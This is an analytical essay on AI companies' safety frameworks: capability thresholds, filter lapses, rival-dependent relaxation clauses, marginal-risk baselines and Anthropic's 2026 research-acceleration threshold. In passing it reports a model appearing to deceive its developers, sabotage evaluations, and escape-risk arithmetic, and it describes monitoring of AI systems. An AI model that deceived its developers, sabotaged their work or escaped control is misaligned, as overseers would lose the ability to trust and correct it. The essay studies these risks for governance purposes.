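In an earlier, separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a third lapse, in which Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. Anthropic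 noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

### Weak points in the thresholds

Even with every filter running, the scheme depends on capability being a good proxy for risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. A test of underlying ability gives the same result for both, although their risks may differ a lot. Risk also depends on defences outside the model. Karnofsky notes that tight control of DNA synthesis could stop a would-be attacker who had excellent advice. The 2023 policy allowed for this by letting Anthropic lower a model's level if society's defences improved.

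Thresholds also cover only the threats a company lists. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic assessed cyberattacks under a separate framework.

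Tests can't always show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For the ability to act alone, the 2023 policy required a model to pass half of a set of tasks to reach the threshold, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. The policy set no such number for weapons. Most of the weapons tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does poorly is probably below the threshold, but one that does well, as Opus 4 did, may or may not have crossed it. Even a poor result may mislead, because better prompting or further training can bring out abilities that the testers missed.

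Treating doubt as a trigger worked for Opus 4 because Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready. It is much harder when the next set of safeguards doesn't exist, because then Anthropic would have to stop if it couldn't rule out that a model needed them. In 2023 Anthropic promised that it would define ASL-4 and its warning signs before training its first ASL-3 model. In April 2025, a month before Opus 4, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) found that the policy still only stated an intention to develop ASL-4 standards and thresholds, although Anthropic had published preliminary sketches. Anthropic nevertheless determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection.

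A company can also move a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's further threshold for help with novel weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" attackers. By August 2026, it applied only to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the threshold under its old wording.

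A change like this can be justified. The early thresholds were guesses, and Zvi accepts that if companies could never relax a rule, they would never write strict ones. But he argues that Anthropic should need much stronger grounds for changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it. He now expects any leading company to find a way round a threshold that its model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. He also expects these companies to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. If he is right, the thresholds help readers predict the company's decisions but do not limit them.

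*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking for such drift by asking what triggers people would have written in 2020. One of its examples is a model appearing to deceive its developers, which has since happened without stopping work.

Anthropic makes most of these decisions itself. Its 2023 policy required board approval for changes, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. The policy mentioned outside audits only in its early ideas about ASL-4. Anthropic (2025) later asked METR to review a pilot report on whether Opus 4 might sabotage its developer's work, and published the review. The trust can now request an external review of the company's risk reports but did not do so for the August 2026 edition. Anthropic did have Claude Mythos 5 check the draft of that edition against internal documents, and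 it published the model's criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Publishing these criticisms was unusually open, but a check by the company's own model does not replace an independent audit.

### Whether developers should put a number on the risk

The most thorough critique of this kind of framework is a paper by Collman and colleagues, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose contributors speak only for themselves. The paper examines policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concludes that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how to estimate it. For example, Anthropic promises in its 2025 policy to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without giving a figure.

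Their main argument is that companies leave out some of the risk. Companies treat a capability test as an upper bound on what a model can do, although it gives only a lower bound, and guarding against a list of dangers leaves out those that nobody listed. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including unknown threats, along with the reliability of their safeguards and the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability. Developers should then state how much residual risk they would accept and, if the estimate exceeds it, either stop or explain publicly why continuing is worthwhile.

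They also noticed that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to plan its finances for a possible pause. No other company they reviewed had made such a promise. Anthropic's promise to pause remained, but a promise like that is harder to keep if the company hasn't prepared for the lost income.

One objection is that the numbers would be guesses. Collman and colleagues answer that others can challenge and improve a guess only if it is published, and that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. The comparison is only partly fair, since NASA can test its components and study past failures. But outsiders could learn something even from a wide range. A company that put the yearly risk of catastrophe between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 would be admitting that it could not show it met a limit of 1 in 10,000.

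Collman and colleagues believe that building superintelligence with current understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest estimates to support stopping. Their argument about missing numbers doesn't depend on this belief, because a reader who thinks the risk is small has just as much reason to want to know how small it is.

Karnofsky had conceded several of these points before they wrote. He accepted that nobody may ever be able to rule out completely that a model has crossed a threshold, and that today's commitments may look misguided within a year or two. He defends the commitments as prototypes. Companies learn which tests and safeguards work by using them, and regulators can later adopt what has proved practical. He also argues that imperfect foresight is less of a problem than it seems, because one precaution often protects against many threats. Strong security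 for model weights, for instance, would also help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024), a later article, makes a broader case for putting risk management into practice early and revising it repeatedly.

This is a good argument for having if-then commitments, but a weaker one for relying on them to show that a model is safe enough. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold back companies racing for large profits, and thinks governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. Learning by revision also works only if the early mistakes are survivable. Anthropic found the hole in its contractors' filters, closed it and told other developers what to look for, much as Karnofsky would hope. But the hole had been open for eleven months,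 and if someone had used it to build a weapon, it would have been too late to fix the filters.

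## Clauses that let a company relax when a rival is less careful

Anthropic's first policy took no account of how careful its competitors were, except in an emergency. In October 2024 the company added a broader exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI adopted related wording over the next six months. By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models. Where such a clause applies, a company judges how much risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' models, instead of holding it to an absolute standard.

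### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy. The framework covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI promises not to release one until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too.

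The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
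- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to prove it.

The last condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of harmful uses and a rival's block 50 percent (both figures are invented). OpenAI could go down to 51 percent and still be more protective, although it would let through 49 harmful uses in 100 instead of one. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet the condition. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully", and the clause does not commit it to restoring the safeguards if the rival improves.

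Competitors also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the advisory group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step.

OpenAI's capability thresholds are firmer. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Because those dates are fixed, a rival's release can change how OpenAI responds to a dangerous model, but not whether the model counts as dangerous.

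Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause. They singled out the line in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements", from its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next sentence of the announcement sets out the conditions.

### How the other companies word it

| Company and date | When rivals matter | What the company may do | Conditions in the clause |
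|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | The four above |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act |
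| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjust its security levels | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | The harm could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below the "critical" threshold | None |

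Anthropic's clause is looser than OpenAI's in one respect, because a rival only has to "be on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could relax based on a forecast. Anthropic's is the only one of these clauses with a plan for the total risk, which is that Anthropic would have to campaign for regulation to reduce it. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 survey of its member companies' policies, adds that Anthropic promised to stay more conservative than the rival. The passage that Williams and colleagues reproduce does not include that promise.

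Google DeepMind narrowed its clause in September 2025. The earlier version put the company's adoption of the whole framework in doubt if other companies didn't follow. The later one mainly concerns protecting model weights from theft. The reasoning is easier to accept there, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when an equally capable one is less well protected. But the company still says the "social value" of some safeguards falls sharply unless the whole industry adopts them.

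Meta built the comparison with other models into its threshold. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, by which Meta means one that "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, either model could enable the catastrophe without the other, so neither would be critical by this test.

Williams and colleagues think AI companies that relax their safeguards could face claims similar to those against asbestos mine owners. They describe a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. The researchers also think a company that had already recognised a risk and guarded against it would struggle to argue that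 the harm was unforeseeable.

Like Microsoft, Amazon compares its models with tools that are already available. Its example is internet search, and it is unclear whether rival models also count.

### Which clauses still stand

OpenAI's clause was still in place in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on September 1 that a new model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, applied the same framework and linked to the April 2025 version.

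Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. It has no clause about rivals, and it bars OpenAI from releasing a model without further safeguards if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI has named this document as its framework under California's law, and the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under the older policy, it would still have to defend the result as acceptable under the newer one. It is uncertain how much this would restrain OpenAI, since the company also decides what is acceptable.

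Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and changed the form of its commitments about competitors. Meta has published a fuller framework since Williams and colleagues examined its first one.

No company appears to have announced using such a clause. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. Google DeepMind and Meta made no such promise, so either could have used its clause without outsiders knowing.

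### The case for relaxing

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A second company has an equally capable model behind expensive filters. Attackers blocked by the filters can use the free model instead, so the filters prevent very little. They still use computing power and block some legitimate biologists. The company might protect more people by spending the money elsewhere, for example on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

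Competition strengthens the argument for these clauses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. If customers leave a careful company for a careless one, more of the world's AI use moves to models with weaker safeguards, so restraint could raise the total risk. A free rival model is also plausible. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, describes how Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are helping to close the capability gap with the United States.

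How far this goes depends on how many attackers would actually switch. Let r be the yearly risk that a company's safeguards would prevent if no other model offered the same help, and s the share of that risk that comes back because attackers turn to a rival's model. Then

benefit of keeping the safeguards = (1 − s) × r

If every attacker switches successfully, s is 1 and the benefit is zero. Suppose instead that s is 0.95 and r is 1 in 100. The safeguards have lost 95 percent of their value, but they still prevent a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, which is five times the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier invented example. The company would be wrong to remove them, even though it could truthfully say they had become mostly pointless.

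### What a company would have to know

Before relaxing, a company would have to establish how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and what would happen to the total risk. Williams and colleagues find that the published frameworks don't explain how companies would do any of this.

A model's capability is hard to judge, even for the company that built it. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. For a competitor's model, it might have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, use different methods or exaggerate what the model can do. Overestimating the rival is the dangerous mistake here, because the company could then relax without a valid reason.

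When a company judges a rival's safeguards, the danger is that it will underestimate them. Companies keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and others don't show in a model's answers. Two companies can also get the same result by different methods, so the lack of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence that a rival is less careful. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that its filters were off on its contractors' platforms, which suggests that it could be sure of little about another company's filters.

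Both judgements are much easier for open-weight models, because anyone can run the tests and a determined user can almost certainly remove the safeguards. Joint testing would help with closed models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's. The clauses would be easier to defend if they applied only when a rival's model is open-weight or has been jointly tested, but neither company limited them in this way.

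The effect on total risk is the hardest part. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total to stay the same, even if the two models were equally capable:

| Condition | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's risky model | They may only know the famous one, or may not realise that any model can help them |
| They can switch to it easily | An open-weight model needs hardware and some skill to run, and they may already be using the other company's product |
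| Having two risky models is no better than having one | One may be good at the steps where the other is weak |

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The first two determine s in the formula above. If a fifth of attackers have never heard of the rival's model, and a quarter of the rest can't get it to work, s is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and the safeguards keep 40 percent of their value. The third condition fails if two models together allow an attack that neither allows alone. In that case relaxing creates a new risk, and the formula understates the harm.

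A company would also have to get all three judgements right. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being correct, all three would be correct only about half the time. In practice the errors would probably all lean towards finding the rival dangerous and careless, because that conclusion saves the company money. Other people would bear most of the harm if it were mistaken.

### Accidents and loss of control

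The argument about switching applies only to people who are looking for help with something harmful, and many harms from AI don't involve anyone like that. Models have given bad medical advice and encouraged delusions, and the number of people hurt depends on how many use a model with weak protections. Suppose such a model seriously harms one user in a million each year. A rival with 10 million users would harm 10 people. If a company with 100 million users then adopted the same weak protections, it would harm another 100.

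The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. A second model like it roughly doubles the risk, to 1.99 percent if the chances are independent, and six would bring it to about 5.9 percent. The total would be lower if the chances overlapped, for example because all the companies used the same flawed training method. But escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour, which would increase the risk.

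*marginal risk is bs* draws a comparison with a virus laboratory so poorly secured that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11 percent over a year. If a second laboratory is just as careless, the combined yearly risk is about 21 percent, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

OpenAI's clause covers self-improvement on the same terms as biology and cybersecurity, although OpenAI's stated worry about self-improvement is that people could lose control of the AI system. A rival's recklessness gives OpenAI no reason to think its own model is less likely to escape.

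### A baseline that moves

Even if companies had perfect information and only had to worry about misuse, they would still have to decide what to compare a new model with. In *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, a 2025 workshop paper apparently also listed as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Michael Chen and Jide Alaga describe two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with each dangerous release. Chen and Alaga warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can seem to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

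Suppose companies treat any increase in risk of up to 5 percent as small, and each new model raises the existing total risk by 5 percent. After n releases, the total risk will have grown by a factor of 1.05ⁿ.

| Releases | Total risk compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.63 |
| 15 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 2.65 |

Twenty releases that each passed have multiplied the risk by about 2.65. Six companies that each released one such model every three months would reach twenty releases within a year. With a fixed baseline, the first release would use up the whole allowance, and the rule would block the second because it would bring the total risk to 1.1025 times the starting level.

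Stating the permitted increase as a percentage makes the problem worse because the allowance grows along with the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any permitted increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. If each release could add only 5 percent of the original risk, twenty releases would double the risk, whereas compounding 5 percent increases would multiply it by 2.65. The risk would grow more slowly, but the rule would still set no limit on the total.

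The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, calls this problem "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. But it also objects that fixed baselines could hold back companies whose rivals are less strict, that companies may not be able to keep to them without shared industry rules, and that they ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI.

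The last objection is the easiest to answer. A company can update its baseline for changes such as cheaper laboratory equipment while leaving out other developers' models. The other objections depend on which risk the fixed limit covers. A careful company might be unable to meet a limit on the total risk from all AI, because its rivals might already have exceeded it. It can always meet a limit on the risk from its own models, though it may lose business by doing so. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology already works this way for measuring capability. The company could have used the same baseline to decide how strong its safeguards must be.

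The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to do the same. That would make comparisons more accurate, but the industry standard can fall, so risk creep could continue. Chen and Alaga ask developers to say which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the combined risk could rise undetected while companies use different baselines. In older industries, accidents usually reveal this kind of drift. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some possible harms from AI are irreversible or global, so there may be no smaller accident to learn from.

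### Whether the clauses encourage a race

Risk can also rise suddenly if several companies tie their safeguards to those of their rivals. The least responsible developer then in effect sets the standard for all of them, and Williams and colleagues think a single defector could set off a rapid decline in safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could start before anyone has defected, because companies that take into account the dangerous models they expect from competitors may each behave recklessly partly on the assumption that the others will.

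OpenAI wrote its fourth condition to avoid such a race, and the condition would work between two companies that both followed it. They could not keep undercutting each other, because they can't both be more protective than the other. The condition doesn't help if a careless third company follows no such rule. Both of the others could lower their safeguards to just above that company's level without breaking their promises.

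There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The researchers conclude that competition can lead to unsafe choices even when people don't underestimate the danger. A simple game doesn't capture the effects of a company's reputation, the law or staff with strong views, so the result is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how strongly it affects AI developers.

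Comparing risks with those of others is not always reckless. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that in research on dangerous viruses, people sometimes accept that one more laboratory adds little risk when several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight. They add that an airline would be very unlikely to persuade its regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

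## Anthropic's 2026 policy and its two sets of plans

The clause that Anthropic added in October 2024 made an exception to its rules for cases where rivals were careless. In February 2026, the company rewrote the rules themselves with rivals in mind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic commits to the more demanding standard only in certain competitive situations. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

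### Why Anthropic gave up the old promise

Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if necessary.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. One was that its tests rarely established whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing doesn't show whether they have crossed the threshold, a problem that also arose with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

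Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and it describes the highest, SL5, as "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its own fourth and fifth levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Openly rewriting the policy was more honest, because loose definitions would have kept an absolute standard in name only.

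The reason for this is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all developers were careful, but a developer that is careful alone bears the full burden and may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

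### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

The core of the policy is a table of four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic states its own plan beside its recommendation for the industry. This section summarises three of the four.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights |
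| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new types of such weapons | Apply ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | The same for well-funded teams, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, better internal attacks on its own filters, and risk reports with outside review | Neither states nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

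The fourth threshold concerns misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers did not intend) that have enough access and skill to sabotage important work. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for this threshold, as it does for known weapons, but makes no guarantee.

For the other two thresholds, the gap between plan and recommendation is much wider. Anthropic's ASL-3 security was never meant to stop a state that targets the company, whereas SL4 is only one step below the level that RAND considers out of reach. For automated research, the policy recommends controls that would restrain even the company's chief executive. Anthropic expects to lead the industry at this stage but says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Under the old scheme of levels, Anthropic had to do more as its models became more dangerous. In the new policy, the recommendations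 still become stricter as the danger grows, but the company's promises fall further short of them.

Anthropic sets out its plans in more detail in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the roadmap's targets public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has missed it. One goal was to have an internal method that could find ways round its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

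### Arguments in place of lists

Earlier versions of the policy attached controls to each safety level. Anthropic decided that fixed lists were too rigid for future models, because it can't predict which tests and safeguards they will need. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that certain people, or the AI itself, won't cause a catastrophe. Developers can choose their own safeguards if they can make that argument.

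In the earlier notation, the old rule required safeguards m\* for a model with capability c\*. The new recommendation is closer to the absolute test, R(c, m) ≤ T, because it concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place. But Anthropic expresses the tolerance T only in words, such as "not significantly more likely", so honest readers could disagree about whether a model passes.

An advantage of this approach is that a developer arguing its case would need to consider every route to the model. A company can install every control on a list and still leave a way round them, as Anthropic did when its filters were off for contractors. But Anthropic's standard for known weapons mentions only product use and stolen weights, and a contractor's workplace tool is arguably neither. Anthropic explicitly asks developers to consider less restricted internal tools only at the threshold for automated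 research.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can check whether a control exists much more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and recommends that independent bodies eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that decision for Anthropic.

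### When rivals oblige Anthropic to wait

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's promises about competitors. Two of these promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
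| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's policy comes closest to the old absolute promise when the company has a clear lead, but the obligation to wait ends when the lead does. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs twelve months to secure its model. It must wait four months, but may then continue because a competitor has caught up, even though eight months of work remain and the risk is as high as before.

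Anthropic must be as safe as its close competitors if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. The rule compares Anthropic with its peers, but it applies only when those peers meet an absolute standard. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the rule, as is one that discloses too little for Anthropic to judge its safety. If four competitors each had an independent 50 percent chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all four would meet it would be one in 16.

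The promise about better safeguards applies to a single measure, such as a more accurate filter, and can take effect even when other rivals are careless. It should spread cheap improvements through the industry, but it does much less to spread expensive ones, and security against attacks by states would be very expensive.

None of the promises covers the case that worries people most, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them has not shown that it is safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its record of changes.

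### Decisions that rest on marginal risk

Anthropic has extra duties if it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little to it. Its next risk report, a regular public account of the dangers from its models, must then cover four matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
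- how this comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model accounts for only a small share of the total risk.

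These duties are stricter than anything OpenAI attached to its own clause about rivals, apart from OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival. They make it harder for Anthropic to relax its standards quietly, and they involve people who don't run the company day to day. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role, so it decides whether it needs their approval. The trust isn't fully independent either. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

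### Research at twice the pace

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the threshold for automated AI research, the most demanding in its table. METR had just completed an unusually close study of the company, in which its staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

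The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on this index, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, it accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic's pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one.

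These figures put Anthropic close to its threshold but don't show that it had crossed it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double. In that case, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

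Researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to achieve this. If computing power still grew threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then assumes that human labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better methods:

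pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the pace takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, puts the required speed-up at four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The model is very simple, but it suggests that the threshold comes late, after AI has transformed the work. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements.

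*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the prospectus amendments in which Anthropic announced its decision. On November 2 the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is compatible with the November 9 assessment, which was about a single model rather than where the company's research is heading.

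Zinner defends the use of expectations. By the time benchmarks reveal an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for them will take precautions too late. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Claude Opus 4, when doubt was enough for it to adopt stronger safeguards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the evidence might help other developers speed up.

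Anthropic had also changed the threshold in July so that AI no longer counts if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be much slower without it. METR, which reviewed part of the company's August risk report, thinks it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the change took effect, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

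### What the November decision requires

Anthropic's own plan for automated research takes effect once the threshold is met. The company must complete ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April 2026, and keep central logs of all critical AI development. It plans to use AI to search these logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It must also test Claude's goals and behaviour systematically and report on its progress, with at least one outside expert reviewing the reports.

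Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the last appeared in August, so the next is due by February 2027. In it, the company must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. Anthropic must therefore still report on the absolute standard, even when it doesn't have to meet it.

Some duties depend on a particular model. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A full outside review is required when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model. A forecast about future models doesn't clearly trigger either rule.

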